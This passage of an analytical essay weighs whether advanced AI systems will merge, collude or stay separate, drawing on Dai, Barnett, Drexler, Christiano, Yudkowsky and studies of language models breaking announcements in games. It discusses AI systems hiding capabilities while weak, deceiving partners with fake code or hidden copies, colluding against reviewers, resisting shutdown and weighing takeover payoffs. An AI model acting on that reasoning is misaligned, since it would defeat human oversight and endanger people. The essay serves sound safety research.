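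Glass replaced the code with plain English. He described nine strategies in short documents and paired them in a game where one player decides alone whether to share a sum or keep it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and made the decision that the deciding player's document called for. Strategies that shared with cooperators did best, and the one that always kept everything came last. But the game favoured sharing, because receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. More importantly, no player could break the promises in its document, because Claude made the decision.

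Without such a judge, models often break their word. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models made a private plan, announced a move and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90% of their broken announcements in advance. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round.

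Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measured how much enforcement helps. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. On their own, they achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved between 23% and 32% when they could see each other's past behaviour but changed partners every round. They achieved 80% when they could propose contracts, vote on them and rely on the game to make the agreed payments, and 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published rule. These models could evidently find a compromise when something outside them enforced it.

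Contracts and mediators let AI systems bind themselves to agreements, so the systems might form a group agent without merging. But in every experiment where commitments held, the researchers' software enforced them. Outside an experiment, a model can show its partner a cooperative program, but this proves little about what the model will do unless something forces it to act through that program.

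### Networks without utility functions

A more basic objection to merging is that trained networks have no explicit utility functions to combine. A language model's weights do not include a list of outcomes with a number beside each. Its preferences may also change with the wording of a question, in which case there may be no single set of preferences to represent. Harsanyi's theorem does not help in that case because it assumes that each party has a consistent utility function.

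One reply is that the systems would not need to write their goals down. If each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, they could train a successor on a weighted average of the two evaluations. They might also have both networks score the successor's plans directly, without isolating that part. Perhaps some networks mix their goals so thoroughly with everything else that nobody can separate them. Defenders of merging answer that systems with separable goals could combine and would therefore outcompete the others. This assumes that such systems could be nearly as capable in other respects. So far, the most capable AI systems have been networks whose goals nobody knows how to separate, so the assumption needs more support.

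A system could also deceive its partner by showing it code that the system does not actually run, or by keeping a hidden copy of itself on a rented server. Dai answers that the parties should inspect the successor instead of each other. Later defenders of merging add that the parties would build the successor where both can watch, transfer their resources to it gradually and shut themselves down at the end. If A stopped halfway, the successor would already have resources to defend B's share, so A would gain little by cheating.

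Some opportunities for cheating would remain. Each system would prefer the other to shut down first, and A might hand over everything B knows about while keeping a reserve elsewhere. Dai also considers minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same compromise if a trusted third party checked that each had done so. He notes that this process may stop when only two blocs are left, because nobody remains to act as the third party, and people would then face two agents instead of one.

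Building a joint successor also doesn't remove the need for verification, since the AI systems would have to check the successor instead of each other. Dai thought that checking a new system would be much easier than checking an existing one, which is plausible if the builders write its goal in code they can both read. If the successor is a trained network, its builders couldn't tell for certain what goals it had learned by watching the training, just as people can't today. AI systems that could verify a joint successor would therefore have solved much of the alignment problem, and people might be able to use the same methods to check the systems before they merged.

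But A and B might merge before they could be certain that the successor would share their compromise. Suppose each would get nothing if it didn't. A would still do better with a share of 0.58 than with a war worth 0.48 if the successor had at least an 83% chance of working as agreed, and B would need only a 76% chance. If the war would destroy half of the unit instead of a fifth, a chance of about 55% would be enough for A, and B would accept even less. The more destructive war would be, the sooner it would make sense for AI systems to merge, even if they could barely check what they were building.

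## The case that coordination improves by degrees and can be corrected

Matthew Barnett does not claim that AI systems will never merge or bind themselves to agreements. He expects some of them eventually to coordinate with each other much better than people can. But he thinks they will get there in small steps, and that people will still be in charge during the early ones. Some parts of his argument are about technology and others are about how people will respond:

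1. The ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. (Technology)
2. It will rise in small steps, and some AI systems will be better at it than others. (Technology)
3. It does not rise automatically as systems become more intelligent. (Technology)
4. When people hand over control of the world to AI systems, those systems will coordinate only modestly better than people do. (Both)
5. Until then, agency will become concentrated gradually, and no single agent will suddenly emerge. (Technology)
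6. People will therefore be able to predict where the trend is heading. (Both)
7. They will notice the harms before these become extreme. (Human response)
8. They can then pull back if better coordination seems to cost too much. (Human response)

Somebody could therefore accept everything here about technology and still reject the conclusion.

### Intelligence and the handover

Some writers expect very intelligent systems to cooperate because they would follow *logical decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. Two such agents could both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without an enforceable agreement. Barnett replies that this misunderstands the main difficulty of coordination, which is synchronising communication and effort without waste, and is one reason why organisations can become less efficient as they grow.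 Going from ten workers to a hundred raises the number of pairs who might need to communicate from 45 to 4,950, however intelligent the workers are.

This is convincing for large joint projects, such as redesigning a complicated program, but less convincing for collusion. In Yudkowsky's example, the checker only has to keep quiet about a dangerous design, which takes very little synchronising. AI systems might therefore be too disorganised to run a company together but still able to cover for each other.

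The argument depends heavily on the claim about the handover. If it is true, people will never face a flawlessly coordinated coalition while they are in charge, and Barnett is content to leave that problem to "our smarter descendants". One critic asked how he knew a solution would exist by then, since the only solution might be for people to stay in charge. Barnett answered that he did not know, but that smarter agents with more information can usually deal better with a problem that is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable. That is sensible if the decision can wait, but a handover may be irreversible, and Barnett gives little reason to expect it while coordination is still modest. People might hand over control because it is profitable, without checking how well the systems coordinate.

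Coordination only modestly above the human level could also be dangerous. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* shares Barnett's doubts about a takeover by a huge population of AI systems, objecting that the argument for one assumes fluid coordination across the whole population, perhaps better than people could manage. This is a fair objection to the argument as it stands, but a takeover may not need that much coordination. Military coups have succeeded with a small part of the army while the rest stayed in barracks.

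### The wider case for gradual change

Barnett's expectation that coordination will rise in small steps resembles an older argument about AI in general. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, its best-known defender, set it out in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would then go through a period of about 19% between today's 3% or so and a final 100%. His main reason is that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, which would have been useful and so would already have changed the world somewhat.

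Much historical evidence supports this view. British economic output rose along a fairly smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, has collected examples of individual technologies that also improved steadily. One exception is the first nuclear bombs, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier bombs. *MIRI Conversations* uses the term "gradualists" for people who expect steady progress and "catastrophists" for those who, like Yudkowsky, expect a sharp transition around human-level AI.

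The argument applies well to coordination that customers pay for. A firm would buy a team of agents that could finish half of a joint project, so developers have a reason to sell imperfect teams long before they can build excellent ones, and everyone will see these teams improve. The argument applies less well to collusion against overseers, because nobody sells it and few people measure it. Collusion could improve just as smoothly, but there would be no series of products in which people could see the improvement.

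### Smooth change can be fast and hard to see

Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines continuous progress as progress roughly in line with what people would have predicted from past trends, with no project suddenly leaping far ahead of the rest. This definition excludes a break in the trend, but the trend can be very steep. For example, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

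Coordination could improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose groups of ten AI systems can work together reliably, this number takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The groups would have 20 members after a year, 40 after eighteen months and 80 after twenty-one months. Mathematically, the number becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Some limit would stop the growth before then, but if that limit were high, most of the rise would come in the last few weeks. An observer who had worked out the curve in the first year would not be surprised, but might still have no time to act.

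*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that smooth progress would probably take less calendar time than a sudden jump, because developers can use each generation of AI to help build the next. If progress comes in a jump, they may not apply AI seriously to their own work until near the end. Evidence that progress is continuous could therefore be a reason to expect less time.

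People may also miss a gradual change if AI systems hide it. Barnett grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI system with goals unlike ours would have a reason to lie about them while it was weak. Such a system would have the same reason to hide how well it could work with others. Overseers would then see only as much coordination as the systems chose to use, and the real ability could grow for years while the observed level stayed flat. Even without deception, there may be a threshold beyond which a small improvement has a large effect.

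Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people may be able to correct AI systems as they become more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that engineers get only one try, because a method that works on weak systems must also work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Barnett et al. reply that there is a large continuum between an agent with no power and one that can easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off, but it could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when the systems can resist control only in some circumstances. People could use this period to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

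The comparison with Microsoft leaves out an important safeguard. Microsoft's human employees can resign, talk to journalists or testify in court if the company plans something terrible. A group of AI systems might have no members likely to do any of these things.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them, observing problems and patching them. This is good evidence that developers can correct faults that users encounter. But it concerns how well single models follow instructions, so it is weaker evidence that developers could correct a group, and no evidence that they could correct faults that stay hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger of hidden faults with dragons that people try to enslave, and that roast their masters once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues reply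 that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That is true, but a dangerous AI system could still behave well until it is strong, leaving its overseers nothing to patch in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues consider such hidden motives implausible without specific evidence for them. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much reassurance to take from good behaviour by systems that could not yet gain much by behaving badly.

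If people noticed a problem, they could limit how well the systems coordinate. A machine-learning engineer who commented on Barnett's argument suggested isolating systems from each other, shortening their memories and restricting their communication to messages in a fixed, sparse format. These measures would probably weaken collusion, but they would also make the systems worse at the joint work people bought them to do.

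### Could one agent get far enough ahead?

Barnett's argument about coordination is part of his broader case against the idea that an AI, or a united group of AIs, will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it violently. In the story he disputes, an AI with goals unlike ours hides them while it is weak, strikes suddenly once it is strong enough, and then reshapes the world ruthlessly. He accepts the first half of this story for the sake of argument, but he thinks such systems would then compromise and trade within a legal system descended from ours, in which people could keep their property and grow rich from it even if they had little power.

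One of Barnett's reasons is a forecast from *reference classes*, groups of similar past cases. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all distributed very unequally, but a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. The largest share can be far smaller than that even when the distribution is very unequal. For example, if the second-largest holder has half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on, the largest of ten holders has about 34% of the total, and the largest of a hundred about 19%. Barnett concludes that a single agent is unlikely to be able to take over the world easily. Revolutions do happen, however, and he puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, with a higher chance in the very long run.

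The forecast depends on which cases the class includes. Within most countries, one government controls nearly all the organised force, and such governments often grew out of many competing powers. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin grew stronger for more than a century and then conquered its last six rivals in nine years. The rivals had seen the danger and repeatedly allied against Qin, but their alliances collapsed. Power can therefore concentrate gradually, and obviously to everyone, and still end up with a single winner. Barnett's distributions also treat each holder as separate, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely the holders are to combine.

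Critics objected that AI systems may think and act so much faster than people that fifty years could hold as many wars and upheavals as several thousand years of past history. Barnett answered that wars do not seem to have become more frequent as economies grew, and that developers may keep choosing better thinking over faster thinking. He noted that GPT-4 produced text more slowly than GPT-3.5, yet many users preferred it. This is a fair point about one pair of models, but a society of AI systems could still speed up by running more of them in parallel. The record of wars is also weak evidence, because past economic growth never made people think faster.

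Speed also matters for competition between AI developers. Kokotajlo (2019), writing for AI Impacts, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was continuous and spread among many projects. He later found a serious mistake in this argument and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. It describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a lead of four months to three years would equal about thirty years of industrial progress, and an army with weapons thirty years out of date could be in serious trouble. But this shows only how a small lead could become a large one. Rivals might still copy the leader or combine against it, and Kokotajlo expected two or three coalitions of similar strength to be more likely than many separate projects.

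### Why the strong might prefer to trade

Barnett's other main objection is that an AI able to take over the world would usually do better by not trying. War destroys resources, and the AI might lose. People would be so weak that they would pose little threat and defeating them would bring little benefit. An AI that wanted paperclips could get rich legally and buy them.

Barnett is right that there is a deal better than war for everyone, but that deal may not preserve existing property rights. Suppose that AI systems would win a war against people with probability 0.95, and that the war would destroy a tenth of everything. War would then be worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the total to the AI systems and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to people, so both sides would prefer peace if people kept between 4.5% and 14.5%. If people owned 40% at the time, the AI systems would gain more by fighting than by respecting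 existing property rights, and people could avoid a war only by giving up most of what they owned. Even so, a tenth of a much larger economy might leave people richer than they are today.

The damage from the war also has to be compared with what the winner could gain later. One critic imagined AI systems that could build structures to capture most of the sun's energy. Such systems might think a war worth fighting even if it set them back fifty years. People would also remain an indirect threat as long as they could build new AI systems with different goals.

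The most serious objection is that misaligned AI systems might have a reason to act quickly. If they gained an advantage over people, they might expect to lose it soon, because people could use AI to get better at alignment or replace the current systems with a new generation. A large transfer of power is hard to negotiate in a short time. Suppose AI systems could own property but not vote, and acquired more than 95% of all capital within a few years. Human governments would be tempted to tax most of it away, and the AI systems could foresee this. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and a stronger argument for expecting a violent takeover than the others he had been answering. His general answer is to build institutions that can adapt before anyone feels forced to attempt a coup.

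### Rights and the power to enforce them

One such adaptation would be to give AI systems legal rights, which Barnett (2024) proposed in *Consider granting AIs freedom* as an alternative to relying on control alone. AI systems that could pursue their goals openly within the law would have less reason to deceive people, and both sides could gain from negotiation and trade. Legal rights might also remove a grievance that could otherwise unite very different AI systems against humanity.

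*AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a more detailed case for allowing AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The article argues that without these rights, people and AI systems would each do best by permanently disempowering the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The rights would let the two sides make many small trades, so each could expect future gains worth protecting.

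The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier show why repetition helps. Two players who keep cooperating get 2 points each per round. Suppose that if one defects, the other never cooperates again. The defector gets 3 points in that round, and both players get 1 point in every later round. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Cooperating earns a player an average total of 2/(1 − δ) points, and defecting earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is one half or more.

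The calculation assumes that the victim of a defection can still retaliate. An AI that could permanently disempower people would not have to fear that they would refuse to trade with it later. Repeated trade is therefore a good reason for peace between sides that can hurt each other, but that reason weakens as an AI approaches a decisive strategic advantage. *Beyond Control* adds that fines could deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose, but this depends on someone being able to collect them.

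In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied to Hanson that AI systems able to merge would not need law among themselves. Barnett answers a weaker version of this worry, saying that a group whose members coordinate unusually well need not cause the legal system to collapse. That seems right, since companies that secretly fix prices rarely want to abolish the courts. But their customers still pay too much, so a legal system can survive without protecting everyone in it.

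Critics also raised the colonisation of Africa and the Americas. Barnett replied that colonial wars took place between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AI systems would inherit our institutions. But a favourable ruling from the stronger side's courts has not always protected the weaker side. In 1832, the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later, soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to leave that land.

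People would be safer if powerful AI systems relied on the same law that protects people to protect themselves from each other. An AI that helped take human property might then worry that it would be the next target, and so might defend people's rights for its own sake. But this protection would be weaker if the systems could agree to exclude only humans from the law, and it would disappear if they merged into one agent.

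## The case that many AI systems will remain many

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each doing a certain kind of task. He objects that researchers usually imagine it as a mind pursuing goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He thinks the fear of a united AI rests on this mistaken picture of intelligence. In later comments, he describes intelligence as a property, like the capacity to solve problems, rather than a thing, like a mind.

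His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes how such services could carry out a large project. Several AI models compete to propose plans. People choose one, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems in the plans. Specialised agents then carry out the parts, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. If a city built a hospital this way, the system that drew up the winning plan would have no part in the construction and would not need to want a hospital. An observer could still predict what the project as a whole would do by assuming that it aims at a finished hospital. The project may therefore be an agent in the sense that a construction company is, but people would have chosen its aim and could change it.

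Drexler's picture has held up only in part. He published it shortly before developers discovered how much a single language model could do, and people now use the same few models for writing, programming and legal questions. Critics add that millions of running copies are not millions of AIs, since those who expected a single AI always assumed that it would copy itself. In Drexler's defence, developers still sell these models largely as services, and one model can play very different roles.

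### What collusion requires

Drexler's argument about collusion doesn't depend on the parts being weak. He assumes that each system could be superintelligent and untrustworthy, and asks what would let such systems deceive people together. He lists six conditions that help them and six that hinder them:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
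| it works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| any two of them can communicate | information flows only through limited channels |
| they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

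Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. For example, competing proposals give better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes.

Suppose several AI systems review a new medicine, and a dangerous flaw will stay hidden only if all of them keep quiet. If each has a 10% chance of reporting the flaw, independently of the others, the probability that ten reviewers all keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty reviewers, it falls to about 0.5%. But if the fifty are copies that all respond the same way, the probability is still 90%. Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they differ, and Drexler agrees that overseers must sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information.

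One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that large conspiracies are more exposed to defectors. He is right about cover-ups, which fail if one member talks, but the reader is right about coups, which need only enough members to win. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for systems that answer questions and check each other's answers, and weaker for systems that control weapons or money.

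Repeated interaction lets systems reward and punish each other. A system that answers one question and then starts afresh has no record of which systems covered for it before, and it may not be able to tell whether the question is a test. But agents that work on a joint project for days need memory and a way to exchange messages. As firms buy more of this work, they will recreate several of the conditions on the left.

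Drexler claims only that some arrangements make collusion very unlikely. He therefore rejects objections that only describe one arrangement that would fail, and says that dismissing the whole approach would take "something like a theorem". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligences would inevitably collude. But it does not show that AI systems will remain many, because that depends on which arrangements people build.

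### Which systems would training produce?

Yudkowsky, replying to Drexler on LessWrong, accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate with each other, just as some possible set would cooperate with humanity. He said the important question is which of these sets developers can reach by training enormous neural networks that nobody understands. He expects systems trained this way to see that they would all do better by cooperating. Each could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

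This reasoning might work even for systems that have never exchanged a message. Drexler answers that a system able to infer that others like itself exist could also infer that there are judges and competitors unlike itself, and would then see that a plot was likely to fail. So greater intelligence doesn't by itself determine whether systems would plot together, because a clever system's conclusion would depend on how varied the others really were.

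Conflicting goals alone may not stop AI systems from cooperating. Suppose that two systems can overpower people together and then toss a coin for the universe, and that people will switch both off if they don't. If each values owning the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0, the plot is worth 0.5 to each and being switched off is worth 0, so they will cooperate even though their goals are incompatible. Now suppose that each dislikes the other's victory as much as it wants its own, so that losing is worth −1. The plot is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than being switched off. Both cases ignore the possibility that one system might do better by siding with people.

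Yudkowsky agreed that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought that creating them would require far more control over goals than training provides. Another participant replied that reversing a goal is easy, since one system can minimise whatever the other maximises. Developers can reverse the score used in training, but a network's goal may not match that score. Two systems trained on opposite scores may therefore still share the goal of avoiding being switched off.

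Yudkowsky also accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. He asked how people would use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. But if these early failures are little evidence of how stronger systems will behave, no existing system can confirm his prediction either, and his confidence has to come from the argument alone.

Drexler's answer was to use the weaker systems to plan and build physical defences in advance, so that stronger systems could "plan whatever they want, but with limited effect". This would make unity among the stronger systems less dangerous without making it less likely. Drexler thinks people could build such defences quite rapidly, but if Yudkowsky's estimate is about right, they would have six months to finish before the stronger systems arrived.

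### Selecting systems that compete

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano describes a way to keep AI systems from cooperating that doesn't depend on whether they would gain from it. He points out that developers can select for competitive behaviour by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. They could score a critic on how well it objects to another system's proposals and keep searching until they find one whose objections are compelling. Training would change a critic that kept quiet about flaws, even if silence would have benefited it.

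Training can make copies of the same AI system compete, at least in a narrow setting. When a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, training makes the copies try to beat each other, even though winning gains them nothing outside the game.

Christiano therefore divides Yudkowsky's position into the claim that AI systems will cooperate and the claim that training them on tasks whose results people can verify would not make them effective checks on each other. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on both claims, and Christiano complains that Yudkowsky moves between them without establishing either.

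Such training works only if people can tell a good objection from a bad one. Christiano is optimistic that they can, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. A harder problem is that a critic that planned to collude later might criticize other systems as harshly as an honest critic would, until a plot had a real chance of success. Christiano concedes the more general point to Yudkowsky that once systems are capable enough, many different motives could lead them to do well in training, because doing well is how they keep their influence.

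Rivalry may also teach systems some of the skills that collusion requires. Yudkowsky warned that AI systems trained to detect each other's deceptions would have to think about other minds and about deception. He would prefer a system that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds. A system that only checked a rival's bridge design for errors might learn little about the rival's motives, so the danger depends on what the systems are asked to check.

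Christiano's view of the early period gives more support to the idea that AI systems will remain separate. He doubts that reasoning about each other's code will matter much when AI systems first try to cooperate, because trained networks are messy. They would have to study each other's behaviour with much the same tools that people use. If he is right, the programs that cooperate by proof are a poor guide to that period, and people could use the time to learn how AI systems behave towards each other.

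### Why people might build different systems

Developers may also want different systems because varied groups do better research. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to make major discoveries than one superintelligent model. Members with different methods search more widely and are less likely to settle on an early mistake. Some can also take risks while others check the evidence carefully.

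Their example of an early mistake comes from the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people held on to the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. If everyone had reacted to that study in the same way, the research community might have missed the real cause.

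Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI agents differ. Developers can make a model's choice of words more random, give its copies different roles, or build models with different data and designs. Copies with different roles emphasise different things, but they keep the model's gaps in knowledge. If a model knows nothing about a particular chemical reaction, telling it to criticise its own work will probably not reveal the omission. Models with different data and designs are less likely to make the same errors, so they are also better suited to the diverse checks Drexler wants.

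This is a reason to expect some demand for variety, but it is not evidence that the resulting systems would stay separate. Singer and Garzino Demo are recommending a change of course, and they say developers, benchmarks and most safety research currently focus on single models. A diverse team could also be quite coherent. In one arrangement they propose, a lead agent divides a goal among specialists, resolves conflicts and combines the results. They expect AI teams to avoid most of the friction that hampers diverse human teams. Dai started from a similar belief that AI systems could coordinate easily, and concluded that they might merge.

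### Could one system outgrow the rest?

AI systems might not remain separate even if they never collude, because one could become powerful enough to eliminate or control the others. Some writers call this future "AI monotheism" and a lasting balance among many systems "AI polytheism".

How far a leading AI system pulls ahead depends largely on how its head start compares with the time that AI systems take to double their abilities. If the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both double their abilities every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If both double every two weeks, it is about 90 times as capable. Those who expect polytheism point out that training a successor often takes months and that chips and power stations take longer to build. But an AI that could improve without retraining its whole network might avoid some of these delays. A leader could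 also use a brief advantage to break into its rivals' computers and sabotage their training.

A leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several of them together. In multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, a growing empire can use its new land and people to grow faster. Human players anticipate this and form alliances against the strongest player, which often results in two evenly matched blocs. The ancient Chinese states that faced Qin saw the same danger but failed to hold their alliances together, perhaps because real alliances are harder to organise than those in a game.

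This defence against a single dominant AI requires the other systems to coordinate. Systems that can form a stable alliance against a leader may also be able to form one against people. Two blocs are very different from a society of many independent systems, and each bloc might act as one agent. The blocs might even end their stalemate by dividing resources in proportion to their strength, as believers in polytheism concede.

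They also concede that competition could make separate systems more alike. AI systems might copy parts of each other's networks, much as bacteria exchange genes, so that useful traits spread quickly. Systems that used all their resources to copy themselves and gain territory could displace those that used some to help people. Such pressure could give millions of AI systems similar aims, but not a shared one. If each wanted more copies of itself, they would still compete for the same energy and chips.

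### What greater capability would change

Different owners keep their AI systems separate by giving them conflicting tasks and different secrets, even if the owners all rent the same model. This effect weakens if the systems become too capable for their owners to supervise.

Specialisation also tends to weaken, because a developer has less reason to build separate systems for law and biology if one model is excellent at both. Small specialised models may survive because they are cheaper to run, but they would be poor checks on a far more capable general model.

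The effect of greater capability on private information is less clear. A more capable system can infer more from the same evidence. It might also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its program satisfies some rule without revealing anything else about the program. Such proofs would help systems trust each other only if the relevant goals could be expressed in a provable form, which nobody can yet do for a trained network. But more capable systems are also harder to predict, because they have more options and can anticipate attempts to predict them. If all the systems improve together, each may find the others as hard to predict as before.

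AI systems may keep competing even when they are far more intelligent. Two systems that want the same energy will still want it, though they may become better at dividing it peacefully. But their rivalry would not necessarily protect people. Powerful AI systems that each tried to maximise clicks on a different website might hold each other in check indefinitely and still leave people with nothing.

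The forces that pull AI systems together probably strengthen as the systems become more capable. If better models cost more to train, fewer companies will be able to build them, and each will want to spread the cost over more customers, which would lead to more copies of fewer base models. Large size may also cause fewer problems for AI systems than for companies, because copies of one model might have fewer conflicting interests than employees do and exchange data far faster than people can talk. An organisation of such copies could keep growing well past the size at which a human company becomes unwieldy, unless the difficulty of synchronising their work, which Barnett emphasises, limits its growth first.

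Distance is the barrier that greater intelligence can reduce least. A signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. AI systems spread across space could not adjust to each other quickly, however capable they were. But if they started with the same goals and kept them, they could still carry out a common plan.

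## The case that a group can be an agent without its members merging

A company can set out to enter the Brazilian market even if most of its employees have no opinion about Brazil. It gathers information, makes a plan, hires people to carry it out and changes the plan if sales fall short. Its employees remain separate people with their own careers. AI systems might form an agent in the same way, without building a joint successor to pursue a compromise of their goals. If they can, people might face a single agent even if Drexler is right that there will continue to be many separate AI systems.

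### A patchwork of lesser agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes how such a group could arise. Most safety methods assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as one system from one developer, who can test and correct it before release. Tomašev and his colleagues think it might instead appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that pass each task to whichever member has the right skill or tool. The network would be generally intelligent even though none of its members were.

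They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides the work. Another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and another writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have written alone.

Cost is the main reason to expect such networks. A firm has little reason to pay for the most powerful model if a cheap specialised one does the job well enough, and shared communication standards make it easier for agents from different developers to find and use each other. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, as it gained skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator (the program that decides which agent does what). Because no developer would have built the whole network, people might not recognise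 what it had become. Some might even work for it, doing narrow or physical jobs to meet objectives it had set itself.

This argument depends partly on individual agents being limited, and they have since become more capable. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving at this rate, one may become generally intelligent before any patchwork of agents does.

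Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, avoid this problem by starting with members that are already about as capable as a person. They suggest that many such systems could form a fully automated company that has goals and beliefs distinct from those of its members and solves problems no member could. An AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management than a human one.

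Human organisations benefit from specialisation and from doing many things at once, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of copies would gain from working together. They say specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the specialists are one general model with different instructions. Such a group may finish sooner than a single instance without being able to do anything new.

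### Abilities and goals

The financial report shows that a group can have an ability that none of its members has. It doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own, because the goal came from the user who asked for the report. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve tasks beyond any member, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. These warning signs also concern ability, so they could reveal a very capable network but not whether it was pursuing a goal.

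Some groups have abilities that their members lack, but no goals. A stock market combines the knowledge of millions of traders into prices, which no trader could do, but assuming that the market has a goal doesn't help us predict those prices. By contrast, someone who assumes that a termite colony aims to keep its mound intact will correctly predict that it repairs a hole, even though no termite could build a mound alone and probably none has any idea what a mound should look like.

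It can be hard to tell a group's goal from a side effect. Suppose several bots moderate a social network. One hides posts that users report, another promotes posts that keep people reading, and together they push users towards one political party. We could learn more by interfering with this shift. If users start to drift back and the bots change their methods until the drift stops, it is useful to say that the group has a political goal. If the bots carry on as before, the shift is a side effect, though it may do just as much harm.

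What overseers should do depends on whether a group's behavior is a side effect or serves a goal of the group. They can usually stop a side effect by changing the rule that causes it, but a group with a goal may find another way to reach that goal. The goal might also be absent from every member's instructions and weights, so overseers who inspected the members one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

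### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known account of group agency. *Groups as fictional agents* summarises their definition of an agent as something that has beliefs about its environment, goals for how that environment should be, and the capacity to act to achieve those goals. A company can meet this definition by keeping its beliefs in reports and its goals in a business plan, and acting through whichever employees are on duty.

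The conditions are easy to meet. *Instrumental Robots* argues that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably meets them, since it has internal states that track the board and guide it towards winning. A group of a hundred software agents that keep repairing failed tests would probably meet them too. But so would each agent in the group, and we can't tell from the definition whether we gain anything by counting the group as another agent.

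Some philosophers think that calling a group an agent is only a convenient way of talking. On this view, "the company regrets the delay" is shorthand for the attitudes of people who work there. According to *Groups as fictional agents*, Pettit accepts that such talk is metaphorical when applied to the bond market or the electorate, but he holds that certain well-organised groups are real agents. One reason to agree with him is what can happen when a group votes.

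### When a group must overrule its members

Suppose that three instances have to decide whether to release a new version of a program. They agree that it should go out only if the payment code is safe (p) and the database is safe (q). They vote as follows:

| | p: payment code is safe | q: database is safe | p and q: both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Instance 2 | yes | no | no |
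| Instance 3 | no | yes | no |
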